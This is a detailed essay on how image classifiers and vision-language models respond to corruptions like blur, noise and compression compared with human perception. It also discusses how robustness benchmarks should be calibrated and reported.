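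Contrast detection concerns the faintest pattern a person can see on a plain background. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, at about two to four light-dark cycles per degree of their field of vision. If a model had the same sensitivity, patterns at the human threshold would all change its features by about the same amount. None of the models behaved this way, though a few, including DINOv2, were also most sensitive to medium stripes. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, responded inconsistently.

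Many models were less sensitive to broad stripes, which Cai and colleagues suggest may reflect a learned insensitivity to lighting. This would fit the small effect of brightness on accuracy, since uniform brightening is even smoother than a broad stripe. But the researchers didn't test photographs or link the features to classification errors, so the connection is only a possibility.

Contrast masking occurs when one pattern makes another harder to see, as when texture hides noise. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP roughly followed the human results on masking. Cai and colleagues suggest that training gives models more opportunity to learn masking because natural photographs are full of overlapping patterns but rarely contain barely visible stripes on plain backgrounds.

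Contrast constancy is the tendency of clearly visible patterns to appear equally strong whether their details are fine or coarse. It helps an object look the same from different distances. Only DINOv2 and OpenCLIP came close to matching people on a test of contrast constancy, and both responded too weakly to very broad stripes.

Even the most human-like models resemble people more in their response to clearly visible contrast than to contrast near the detection threshold. The comparison depends on some choices, such as treating 60 pixels as one degree of the field of vision. Cai and colleagues also had to give the models fractional pixel values, because rounding to whole grey levels often changes an image by more than the faintest contrast people can detect. A model's similarity to human vision appeared unrelated to how well it performed its usual tasks, so high accuracy on ordinary images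 doesn't show whether a model's features respond to faint damage as human vision does.

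## Corruptions that look minor to people and harm models

A corruption that people barely notice can still lower a model's accuracy. Showing this properly requires measuring how visible the change is, whether people still answer correctly, and how much the model's accuracy drops. In most studies, researchers measure only the drop in the model's accuracy and judge the other two by eye.

### Sequences of slight changes

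In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C that tests whether slight changes to an image make a model's answers unstable. It turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames, using one of ten kinds of change. In most sequences, every frame is a slightly altered copy of the one before, for example shifted sideways by one pixel or rotated a little.

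The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the model's top answer changes. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP = (number of steps at which the answer changes) / (m(n − 1))

Suppose a model's answers over six frames are car, car, truck, truck, truck, car. The answer changes at two of the five steps, so the flip probability is 40%. In noise sequences, each frame after the first is the same clean photograph with fresh noise added, so the formula compares each noisy frame with the clean one instead of with the frame before it. The same six answers would then score 60%. The formula ignores the correct labels, so a model that answered "truck" for every frame would score a perfect 0%.

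As with ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's flip probability by AlexNet's. Multiplying the published ratios by AlexNet's flip probabilities recovers the original values. ResNet-50's prediction changes at about 4.8% of one-pixel slides, or between one and two times over 30 steps. It changes at about 3.0% of brightness steps and 11.3% of scale steps.

Stability is also partly separate from accuracy on corrupted images. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7), but its predictions change less often on ImageNet-P.

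Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test whether people notice the changes. They offer an analogy instead, that people relaxing in front of a rolling sea do not keep changing their description of what they see. We can safely assume that people would name the same object in both frames of a one-pixel slide, though they might see the movement if the frames played as a video.

### Noise near the detection threshold

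Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, tested classifiers on random noise that they call "quasi-imperceptible". They propose the imperceptible corruption error (iCE) as a minimum requirement for robustness, on the grounds that a classifier should generalise in line with human perception. If E is the error rate on clean images and E₁ to Eₙ are the error rates under n kinds of faint noise,

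iCE = [(E₁ − E) + … + (Eₙ − E)] / (n × E)

The result is the average increase in errors as a percentage of the clean error rate. A DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, had these results with standard training and six kinds of noise:

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 5.4% | 23.2% | 37.4% |
| iCE | 17.2% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Extra errors, in percentage points | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

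The last row, calculated from the other two, shows the harm more clearly. The highest iCE, on CIFAR-10, corresponds to fewer than one extra mistake per hundred images. Because iCE divides by the clean error rate, the same increase in error produces a higher iCE for a more accurate model. An increase of half a percentage point gives an iCE of 50% for a model with 1% clean error, but 5% for a model with 10%.

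Siedel and colleagues chose the noise strengths without other participants, by looking at a small set of images with the strongest noise each setting allows. Their judgement seems reasonable for CIFAR. One setting changes each pixel value by at most 0.01, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.006. Another limits the combined size of all the changes, which comes to about 0.009 per value. The average person in Chen and colleagues' flicker test detected noise at 0.009, and would probably need stronger noise to detect it without the flicker. On Tiny ImageNet, the second setting comes to about 0.018, so some viewers might see it.

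Training on noise almost removes the effect but raises the error on clean images. On CIFAR-100, one kind of noise training reduced iCE from 12.4% to zero but raised the clean error from 23.2% to 24.8%. The standard network's error averages 26.1% under the faint noise, so the trained network makes 1.3 fewer mistakes than the standard one per hundred noisy images and 1.6 more per hundred clean images.

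### Low-severity glass blur

*VLM-RobustBench* reports much larger losses. Its main comparison covers nine question-answering models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. All nine have downloadable weights and at most 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest closed models. The paper reports separate results for two more Qwen models that reason at length before answering.

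The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which need specialist knowledge and more reasoning. The benchmark applies 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity, plus seven on-off changes such as mirroring, for a total of 133 settings. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families:

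| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low | middle | high | InternVL3.5: low | middle | high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Elastic transform | 0.8 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |

Low-severity glass blur lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, and every model lost at least 5. Most models lost less as the blur grew stronger, although Molmo2-8B lost slightly more at middle severity than at low.

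On MMMU-Pro, low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on average. This is a larger share of what the picture contributes, because models can answer many of the questions without seeing it. The picture raises accuracy by only 11.9 points on average, and the blur removes about 45% of that gain.

*VLM-RobustBench* also reports how often a corruption lowered a model's score more at one severity level than at the next level up. This happened for 30.2% of model and corruption pairs on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, compared with the roughly 83% expected if the three levels came in random order. Many of these reversals may be trivial. One MMBench question is worth about 0.12 points, so when a corruption has almost no effect, a single answer can reverse the order. The paper rules out sampling variation because the corrupted images are fixed, but a different sample of questions could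 still produce a different order.

They conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty. The results support this best for comparisons between corruption types, such as mild glass blur and strong JPEG compression. Within a type, severity predicts the loss of accuracy fairly well on MMBench, where the average rank correlation is 0.71, but poorly on MMMU-Pro, where it is 0.34. Of the 378 model-corruption pairs at each level on MMBench, accuracy fell by more than 3 points in 26 at low severity, 69 at middle and 171 at high.

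Most corruptions are fairly harmless to these models at low severity. The 26 large losses at that level all come from glass blur, solarising, enlarging the image and shot noise. No model lost more than 3 points on any of the other 38 corruptions.

### How mild the low levels look

*VLM-RobustBench* describes its severity levels as "visually ordered," but it uses hand-chosen parameters and includes no test with people, so the claim that low-severity glass blur looks mild is an assumption.

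The low severity levels probably vary widely in visibility. Low-severity JPEG compression uses a quality setting of 80, while the average person in Chen and colleagues' test noticed compression only once quality fell to about 48. Low-severity darkening removes 30% of the brightness, about twice what people needed to notice it. Solarising inverts every pixel above a threshold, which at low severity is 200 out of 255, so a white wall turns black. Anyone would see that, so the 5.6 points that models lose to low-severity solarising are not evidence that a subtle change harms them.

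Glass blur is harder to judge because the only setting listed is the width of the blur, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 1.3. The corruption also swaps nearby pixels before blurring. If the swapping stays the same at all three levels, a wider blur would smooth over the jagged edges it leaves. The lowest level might then look rougher to people too, in which case the severity labels would be wrong.

People's answers are also untested. Swapped pixels can make small print unreadable, so people might lose some accuracy on questions that involve text. There is some indirect evidence that they would cope with pictures of objects. In Shen and colleagues' recognition experiments, glass blur affected people about as much as other blurs with the same visible change. To settle this, researchers would have to ask people the same questions about the same blurred images.

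Human answers matter even more for the on-off changes. Mirroring a picture left to right lowered the models' MMBench scores by 6.9 points, turning it upside down by 10.3 and inverting its colours by 10.1. A mirrored photograph usually looks natural, but mirroring reverses any text and changes the right answer to "what is on the left?". Inverting the colours changes the right answer to "what colour is the car?". A model that answers correctly about the altered picture can therefore be marked wrong.

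The designers suggest that glass blur and resizing disturb the small square patches that many vision models divide an image into. They do not test this explanation.

### Different answers to nearly identical images

Small shifts and crops leave less doubt about what people would see. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, measured how often such changes altered the answers of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, to multiple-choice questions:

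| Change | Answers that changed | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Rescaling | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Empty box drawn on the image | 4.3% | 4.4% |

An empty box is easy to see, yet it changed fewer answers than a shift did. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to each option, so the changed answers did not come from randomness in text generation. But shifts had only a small effect on accuracy, because they corrected almost as many answers (618) as they made wrong (694).

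The researchers point out that when a model resizes and interpolates its input, a simple geometric change can become a change in fine detail. They link the models' impaired reasoning to a mismatch between an image's coarse and fine detail. Larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, found unstable answers in stronger models too. They slightly changed the exposure of images in M3CoT, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning:

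| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original images | 93.2% | 91.8% | 68.3% | 47.8% |
| Answers that changed | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.6% | 62.4% |

These rates could overstate the effect of exposure changes for two reasons. To build their test sets, Jung and colleagues search among variants of an image for one that changes the model's answer, which takes about 13 model calls on average. If the rates in the table come from such a search, they show how many images have at least one exposure that changes the answer, and a single random change of exposure would alter fewer answers. Models that generate text with some randomness may also change their answers when the image stays the same, so the natural baseline is the flip rate between two runs on the original image.

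Jung and colleagues call the images "nearly identical" and measure the change as ΔE, the average colour difference per pixel. Like PSNR, ΔE is calculated from the images and does not measure what viewers notice.

Their analysis does show how a small change can lead to a different answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences the next. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the same text about two versions of a robot scene until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. The continuations ended in different predictions of the robot's action.

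Such splits mostly happen where the model's two leading tokens have similar probabilities. The gap was less than 0.3 at 93.0% of the points where the texts diverged, compared with 11.7% of other points. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal state only where the gap was small. For exposure changes in Qwen3-VL-8B, this restored 64.5% of the changed answers but also altered about 12% of the answers that had been stable. The partial recovery fits the idea that slight changes can switch which token the model picks when the top two are close. It is weaker evidence for the proposed adjustment, because an existing method restored nearly as many answers (62.8%).

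### Finding a model's most and least noticeable changes

Benchmarks test only the corruptions that their designers think of. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates which small changes a model is most and least sensitive to, and measures how well people see them. These changes depend on the model, so they are not corruptions, but they are meant to compare the model with people rather than make it fail.

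A model's sensitivity to a small change is the distance that its internal responses move, divided by the size of the change. If f(x) is the list of responses to an image x, the matrix

J = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ (∂f/∂x)

contains the sensitivities to all possible small changes. For a change in the direction u, with a total size of 1, the sensitivity is √(uᵀJu). The directions with the highest and lowest sensitivity are eigenvectors of J, hence the name "eigen-distortions".

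For example, suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and a model has two responses to it, 3(a − b) and a + b. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount changes only the first response, with a sensitivity of √18, or about 4.2. Raising both pixels equally changes only the second, with a sensitivity of √2, or about 1.4. The model is therefore three times as sensitive to the change in contrast as to the change in brightness. If it resembles human vision, a change in brightness should have to be about three times as large as a change in contrast before people notice it.

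Berardino and colleagues tested such predictions with six photographs. They measured each viewer's 75% threshold using 120 forced-choice trials per distortion, and divided the threshold for the model's least noticeable change by the threshold for its most noticeable one. A high ratio means that people also find the first change much harder to see than the second.

The early layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects, predicted the thresholds of ten viewers better than its deep layers did. Even the changes that the deep layers predicted would be least noticeable were often fairly easy for people to see. This is the opposite of the problem with faint noise, because the deep layers respond weakly to changes that people notice.

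A second experiment, with 19 viewers, compared models fitted to people's ratings of damaged images. A general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters predicted ratings not used in the fitting slightly better than a 12-parameter model of early human vision did (correlations of 0.86 and 0.82). But the 12-parameter model predicted the detection thresholds much better.

The finding about early layers may not hold in general. *MAME* (2025) also measured human thresholds along directions taken from a network's layers, and found that the first layer matched human sensitivity less well than later ones. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because *MAME* used a summary of each layer's texture statistics, whereas Berardino and colleagues used the layer's responses directly.

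Networks and people also differ in their sensitivity to colour. The colours that a person can't tell apart from a given colour form an ellipse around it. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compared these ellipses with the equivalent regions for more than 50 networks. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the best average overlap was below 0.25. Some of these networks may react to colour changes that people miss, but a low overlap could also mean that a network misses changes people see.

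### Finding the changes that separate models

Testing two distortions per model on people becomes slow when there are many models. In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) instead look for a single pair of distortions to compare a whole set of models. For each model, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its sensitivities to the two distortions. They choose the pair for which this value varies most across the models.

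Suppose model A is four times as sensitive to the first distortion as to the second, and the reverse is true of model B. Their values are ln 4 and −ln 4, or about 1.4 and −1.4. If people detect the first distortion at a strength of 0.01 and the second at 0.03, they are three times as sensitive to the first, so their value is ln 3, or about 1.1. On this image, model A is much closer to human vision.

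The method found a consistent difference between AlexNet and ResNet-50 across 100 photographs. AlexNet was relatively more sensitive to changes in textured, detailed areas, and ResNet-50 to changes in smooth ones. Training both networks on photographs repainted with other textures did not remove this pattern. Training them against adversarial attacks had a larger effect. The adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of colour and shading around edges, while the standard networks were more sensitive to what looks like unstructured noise.

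Feather and colleagues did not measure human thresholds for these distortions, and they leave open how people would compare with the two models. ResNet-50 might be the more human-like of the two, since people see grain more easily in smooth areas than in textured ones.

They looked at distorted images for four simple models of early vision. They scaled each pair of distortions so that one model was equally sensitive to both, then judged by eye whether the two looked equally strong. The most complete model and the simplest one seemed closest to human vision, although the simplest had done worst of the four in Berardino and colleagues' experiment. A single pair of distortions can therefore make a poor model look good, which is one reason to measure thresholds and test more pairs after the search.

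Both methods are exact only for extremely small changes, because they assume that a model's responses change in proportion to the distortion. They suit comparisons near the detection threshold, but may not predict the effects of a larger change such as glass blur.

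## What the divergence means for reading benchmark scores

An average over severity levels can hide whether a model fails on images that people find easy. Here are invented accuracies for people and two models on one corruption:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 95% | 70% | 30% | 78% |
| Model A | 80% | 78% | 76% | 60% | 46% | 68% |
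| Model B | 96% | 92% | 84% | 48% | 20% | 68% |

Both models average 68%. ImageNet-C's formula would give them the same corruption error, because it divides each model's total error by AlexNet's, and their totals are equal. But over the first three levels, where people are nearly always right, model A trails people by 18.7 points on average and model B by 6. Model A makes up the difference at the higher levels, where people often can't recognise the images.

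HMRI, the share of human performance that a model matches, separates the two models a little. If each level counts as an equal slice of visible change, the human accuracies add up to 390 points. Model A falls short by 18, 19, 19 and 10 points at the first four levels, and its lead at level 5 doesn't count:

HMRI for model A = 1 − 66/390 ≈ 0.83

HMRI for model B = 1 − (2 + 5 + 11 + 22 + 10)/390 = 1 − 50/390 ≈ 0.87

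The difference is small because model B loses 32 of its 50 points at levels 4 and 5, where people also make many mistakes. Over the first three levels alone, the values would be 0.81 and 0.94. A score that compares models with people therefore still depends on which severity levels it covers.

### Four uses for a score

Which model is better depends on what the score is for. Each use needs a different kind of calibration:

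| What the score might stand for | Calibration needed | What existing benchmarks supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability wherever people stay reliable | People's accuracy at each strength, on the same task | Human curves for some corruptions, but none in ImageNet-C itself |
| Expected accuracy under real conditions | How often each kind and strength of damage occurs, and evidence that the synthetic version affects models as the real one does | A few comparisons with real weather |
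| Resemblance to human vision | People's answers to individual images, and how far people agree with each other | The 16-category experiments and, in part, LAION-C |
| Whether a person would see that an input is degraded | Detection thresholds for people who have no clean original to compare | Thresholds for a few corruptions, mostly with the original present |

Model B is clearly better by the standard of staying reliable where people do. ImageNet-C alone can't measure this, because its levels fall within the range people tolerate for some corruptions and beyond it for others. Even a benchmark's top level may be easy for people. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of video clips with corrupted pictures and sound, reports that 30 volunteers identified about 89% of 30 hand-picked clips at severity 5, though they could also use the sound and might do worse with the pictures alone.

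Expected accuracy requires no human data at all. It is an average weighted by how often each strength occurs, and the weights can reverse the ranking. Here are two invented deployments for models A and B:

| Deployment | Share of images at levels 1 to 5 | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street camera, mostly clear weather | 60%, 25%, 10%, 4%, 1% | 95.7% | 78.0% | 91.1% |
| Search drone in thick smoke | 0%, 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% | 48.5% | 53.2% | 34.8% |

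Benchmarks usually weight all severity levels equally, which matches neither deployment. Shen and colleagues note that a designer could use other weights, such as giving heavy snow more weight for a system in the Arctic.

The right weights are not enough if synthetic damage affects models differently from real damage. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two for models that label every pixel of a street scene. They trained the models on ordinary street photographs, then tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes and on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at level 3. These are the correlations between the models' synthetic and real scores:

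| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The weak result for brightness is unsurprising, since the corruption lightens images and night darkens them. The fog result is more worrying, because synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow was the best predictor of performance in real snow, although Agnihotri and colleagues point out that the two look different to people. Looking realistic and predicting real performance are therefore separate properties.

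Given the fog result, Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that researchers do not need to collect images in the wild. A correlation also shows only that models with higher synthetic scores tend to have higher real ones. Every model could lose 10 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, and the correlation would still be perfect. Some of the correlation probably arises because strong models do better on everything, so it would be useful to check whether scores on corrupted images predict real-world performance better than scores on clean images do.

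Accuracy doesn't show which images a model gets wrong, so it can't show how closely the model resembles human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the classifiers that best resist adversarial attacks. They agreed with people's judgements 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. Because people also disagree with each other, the most any model could be expected to reach was about 86% to 88%. More robust models did not agree with people more. The study concerns attacks rather than corruptions, but it shows that a model can score high on robustness without judging images as people do.

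Li and colleagues go further and suggest that better scores now indicate less human-like vision. This is plausible for models that already outscore people, because their agreement with people falls whenever they learn to recognise another image that people get wrong. For models below human accuracy, agreement can rise or fall as scores improve.

To measure resemblance fairly, Xu and colleagues divide a model's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other on the same condition. A model with an error consistency of 0.2 with people would score 0.5 if people's consistency with each other were 0.4, but 1 if it were also 0.2. They also found that the wrong categories people chose were more alike across conditions of similar difficulty than across conditions with the same type of corruption. A single score for mild and severe blur may therefore combine two quite different patterns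 of human error.

Visibility matters when a person supervises the system. An operator who sees that a camera image is blurred can slow the vehicle or take over, but unnoticed damage gives no such warning. A model's accuracy doesn't show which failures an operator could anticipate. For example, low-severity glass blur lowers the accuracy of question-answering models more than most stronger corruptions do, but nobody has measured how visible it is.

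Existing thresholds probably make operators look too sensitive, because viewers in most detection experiments could compare the image with a clean original. Goyal and colleagues came closer to an operator's situation by showing people only the distorted image. The majority answer of their three participants was right for every image with Gaussian blur but for only 37.5% of those with white noise. These figures are rough, because the 256 images were spread over 27 distortions, or roughly nine images each. The participants also had to name the distortion rather than detect it, so someone could see grain and still choose the wrong name.

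The same test gives reason to be cautious about asking a model to check its own input. For images that noise removal had smoothed too much, the participants' majority answer was right 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### Whether people should set the standard

The case for a human standard is simplest when a machine takes over a person's job. Hu and colleagues cite crashes in which Tesla cars misclassified emergency vehicles. Before automation, the driver was responsible for seeing those vehicles, so a system that misses them adds a danger even if it is better than people at something else. A human standard also makes failures easier to anticipate. If a system fails only when its supervisor can barely see, the supervisor has some idea when to distrust it.

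One objection to the human standard is that it could reject a useful machine if it ignores where models outperform people. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best models did far better than people on several corruptions. Defenders can reply that the standard is a minimum, and that a designer can report any superiority separately. In the invented example, the MRSI, which measures how far a model exceeds people, is 16/340, or about 0.05, for model A and zero for model B.

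This reply works for the street camera, where model A's strength on badly damaged images rarely helps. It is weaker for the search drone, because model A finds more than people do in thick smoke, and rejecting it for doing worse in clear air could lead to deaths. A human minimum makes most sense when the system will often work in conditions that people handle well, or when nobody will be there to catch its mistakes.

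A second objection is that experiments with brief viewing underestimate people. This objection rests on a distinction in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020). Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A person who fails to name a blurred dog after 200 milliseconds may be able to recognise it with more time.

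How much viewing time matters depends on the image. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014), people who saw an image for 100 milliseconds were about 92% as accurate as when they saw it for two seconds. By contrast, *What takes the brain so long* (2020) used small crops that contain barely enough of an object to identify it, and recognition kept improving as viewing time rose from 200 milliseconds to two seconds. It was higher still when people could look for as long as they liked. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, people with unlimited time answered in two seconds on average, with nearly perfect accuracy.

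If badly corrupted images are like these crops and poses, allowing people only a glance lowers human accuracy most at the severe levels. In the example, people's 70% at level 4 might become 90% with a longer look, which would make model B's 48% a much more serious failure. The order of difficulty may change less with viewing time, since people recognised the same crops best at a glance and with unlimited time.

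Firestone recommends brief viewing for some comparisons, to limit people to something like a network's single forward pass. But his subject is whether people and machines process images alike, which he separates from the engineering goal of building capable machines. For a system that replaces a person, the fair viewing time is the time that person would have. A driver may have a fraction of a second to see a child step into the road, while someone reviewing security footage can study a frame for minutes. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* suggests measuring an image's difficulty by the shortest viewing time people need to recognise it, which avoids fixing the time in advance.

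Researchers can also overestimate people. Firestone warns against comparing machines in poor conditions with an imagined person at their best. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers have scrutinised machine performance far more than the human performance they compare it with. Measuring people under stated conditions addresses both errors.

The third objection is that deployment conditions matter more than human perception. For example, the maker of a warehouse robot has little use for knowing that people tolerate heavy frost. But how often a condition occurs can't alone show which errors are acceptable. If a model is 60% accurate in a common kind of fog, engineers need human accuracy data to know whether a driver would have managed 95% or 55%.

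The two kinds of evidence are more useful together, and a designer can combine them by multiplying the model's shortfall at each level by how often that level occurs. With the street camera's weights, model A falls short of people by 17.9 points on average and model B by 4.5 (leaving out A's lead at level 5). A rare but deadly condition may still need its own limit, because it would barely affect the average.

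### When the corruptions are in the training data

A high score on a corruption benchmark used to suggest that a model could handle unfamiliar corruptions, but a model trained on web images may score well because it saw the same corruptions in training.

Li and colleagues give several kinds of evidence for this. They found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions in the LAION collection. They also measured each benchmark's distance from LAION in a network's features, which was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C. Finally, strong models had similarly high scores on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C differed widely. The last result is the weakest evidence, because a test can be difficult without being unfamiliar. Stickers that hide 92% of an object would make it hard to recognise however often a model had seen stickers.

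*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) approaches the question from the other side, with models that learned from computer-generated images, which mostly lack such damage. These models were much less robust than models trained on real photographs. Many were also worse on clean images, which could explain part of the gap. But SynCLR, a model trained on synthetic images, was more accurate on clean images than MoCo v3, a model trained on real ones, and still did worse on corrupted images:

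| | MoCo v3 (real images) | SynCLR (synthetic images) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Shot noise | 57.1% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 48.7% | 37.5% |
| Snow | 46.3% | 40.4% |

This fits the idea that training on damaged images helps. However, the two models also differ in training method, and synthetic images differ from photographs in other ways besides their lack of damage.

A model's familiarity with a corruption weakens some uses of its score more than others. If a phone app will receive compressed photographs, a model trained on such photographs will do better, and its score is a fair guide to how it will perform there. The score is a poor guide to performance on kinds of damage absent from the model's training, since *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* found that training its networks on one kind of noise did not protect them from another.

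The comparison with people also becomes harder to interpret. Everyone has seen fog and blurred photographs, and Xu and colleagues point out that people have no finite, controlled training set for researchers to inspect. Testing people and models on familiar damage may therefore be fair, but matching people on it does not show that a model can handle new kinds of damage as well as they do. Testing that ability requires corruptions that are unusual for both, such as those in LAION-C, and these will stay unusual for models only if developers keep them out of training. Scores are easier to interpret when developers state which corruptions they used in training and whether they searched the rest of the training data for similar damage.

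### What to report

Benchmark reports should give accuracy on clean images and at every severity level, for each corruption separately. This would distinguish models A and B. Developers can publish an average, but they should state its weights and give the raw accuracies alongside any score divided by AlexNet's errors. Each level also needs enough images. Li and colleagues used 273 images in each of 16 categories, or 4,368 per corruption and level, so that a three-point difference between models would be statistically significant.

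The report should also include the measured visual change at each level. Becker and colleagues show how to do this by keeping an existing benchmark's levels and adding the average PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS for each. They call these measurements "descriptive rather than predictive", meaning they measure how strong a corruption is but not how hard it makes the task. Averages can hide large differences between photographs, so the spread matters too. A plot of how many images fall at each degree of visual change would show gaps like the missing mild noise in ImageNet-C.

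Some accuracy losses have nothing to do with vision, and the report should identify them. In Becker and colleagues' object-detection benchmark, elastic transform warps the picture but does not move the boxes that mark the correct answers, so a detector that finds the warped object perfectly can still score lower. Mirrored text and inverted colours cause similar problems in question answering.

Human curves belong beside the model's results, on the same images and with the same answer options. To make them interpretable, researchers should report:

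- the viewing time, and whether a mask followed the image
- the screen, its size and the viewing distance
- the number of people and answers at each strength
- people's accuracy on clean images under the same conditions
- for detection thresholds, whether viewers could see the original.

The screen can limit what people notice. Firestone notes that some adversarial changes are too small to alter any pixel value on an ordinary display, so a viewer who misses them was shown the same image both times.

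Collecting human data for a benchmark takes a manageable amount of time. Hu and colleagues count only 1,000 seconds of viewing for 5,000 answers per corruption, but this leaves out response time. Shen and colleagues' estimate of about 5.5 hours for 10,000 answers is more realistic. With 10,000 answers per corruption, human curves for all 15 of ImageNet-C's corruptions would take about 83 hours of participants' time, and less if similar corruptions could share data. That is little work for a benchmark that other researchers may use for years. Without these curves, designers can still describe how strong their corruptions are, but they have no basis for calling a level mild or severe for people.

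Finally, the report should include prediction consistency at each severity level, along with the shares of answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, because these changes can largely cancel out in the accuracy figure. For models that generate text with some randomness, developers should also report how many answers change between two runs on the clean images. The equivalent human baseline is how often two people disagree about the same clean image.
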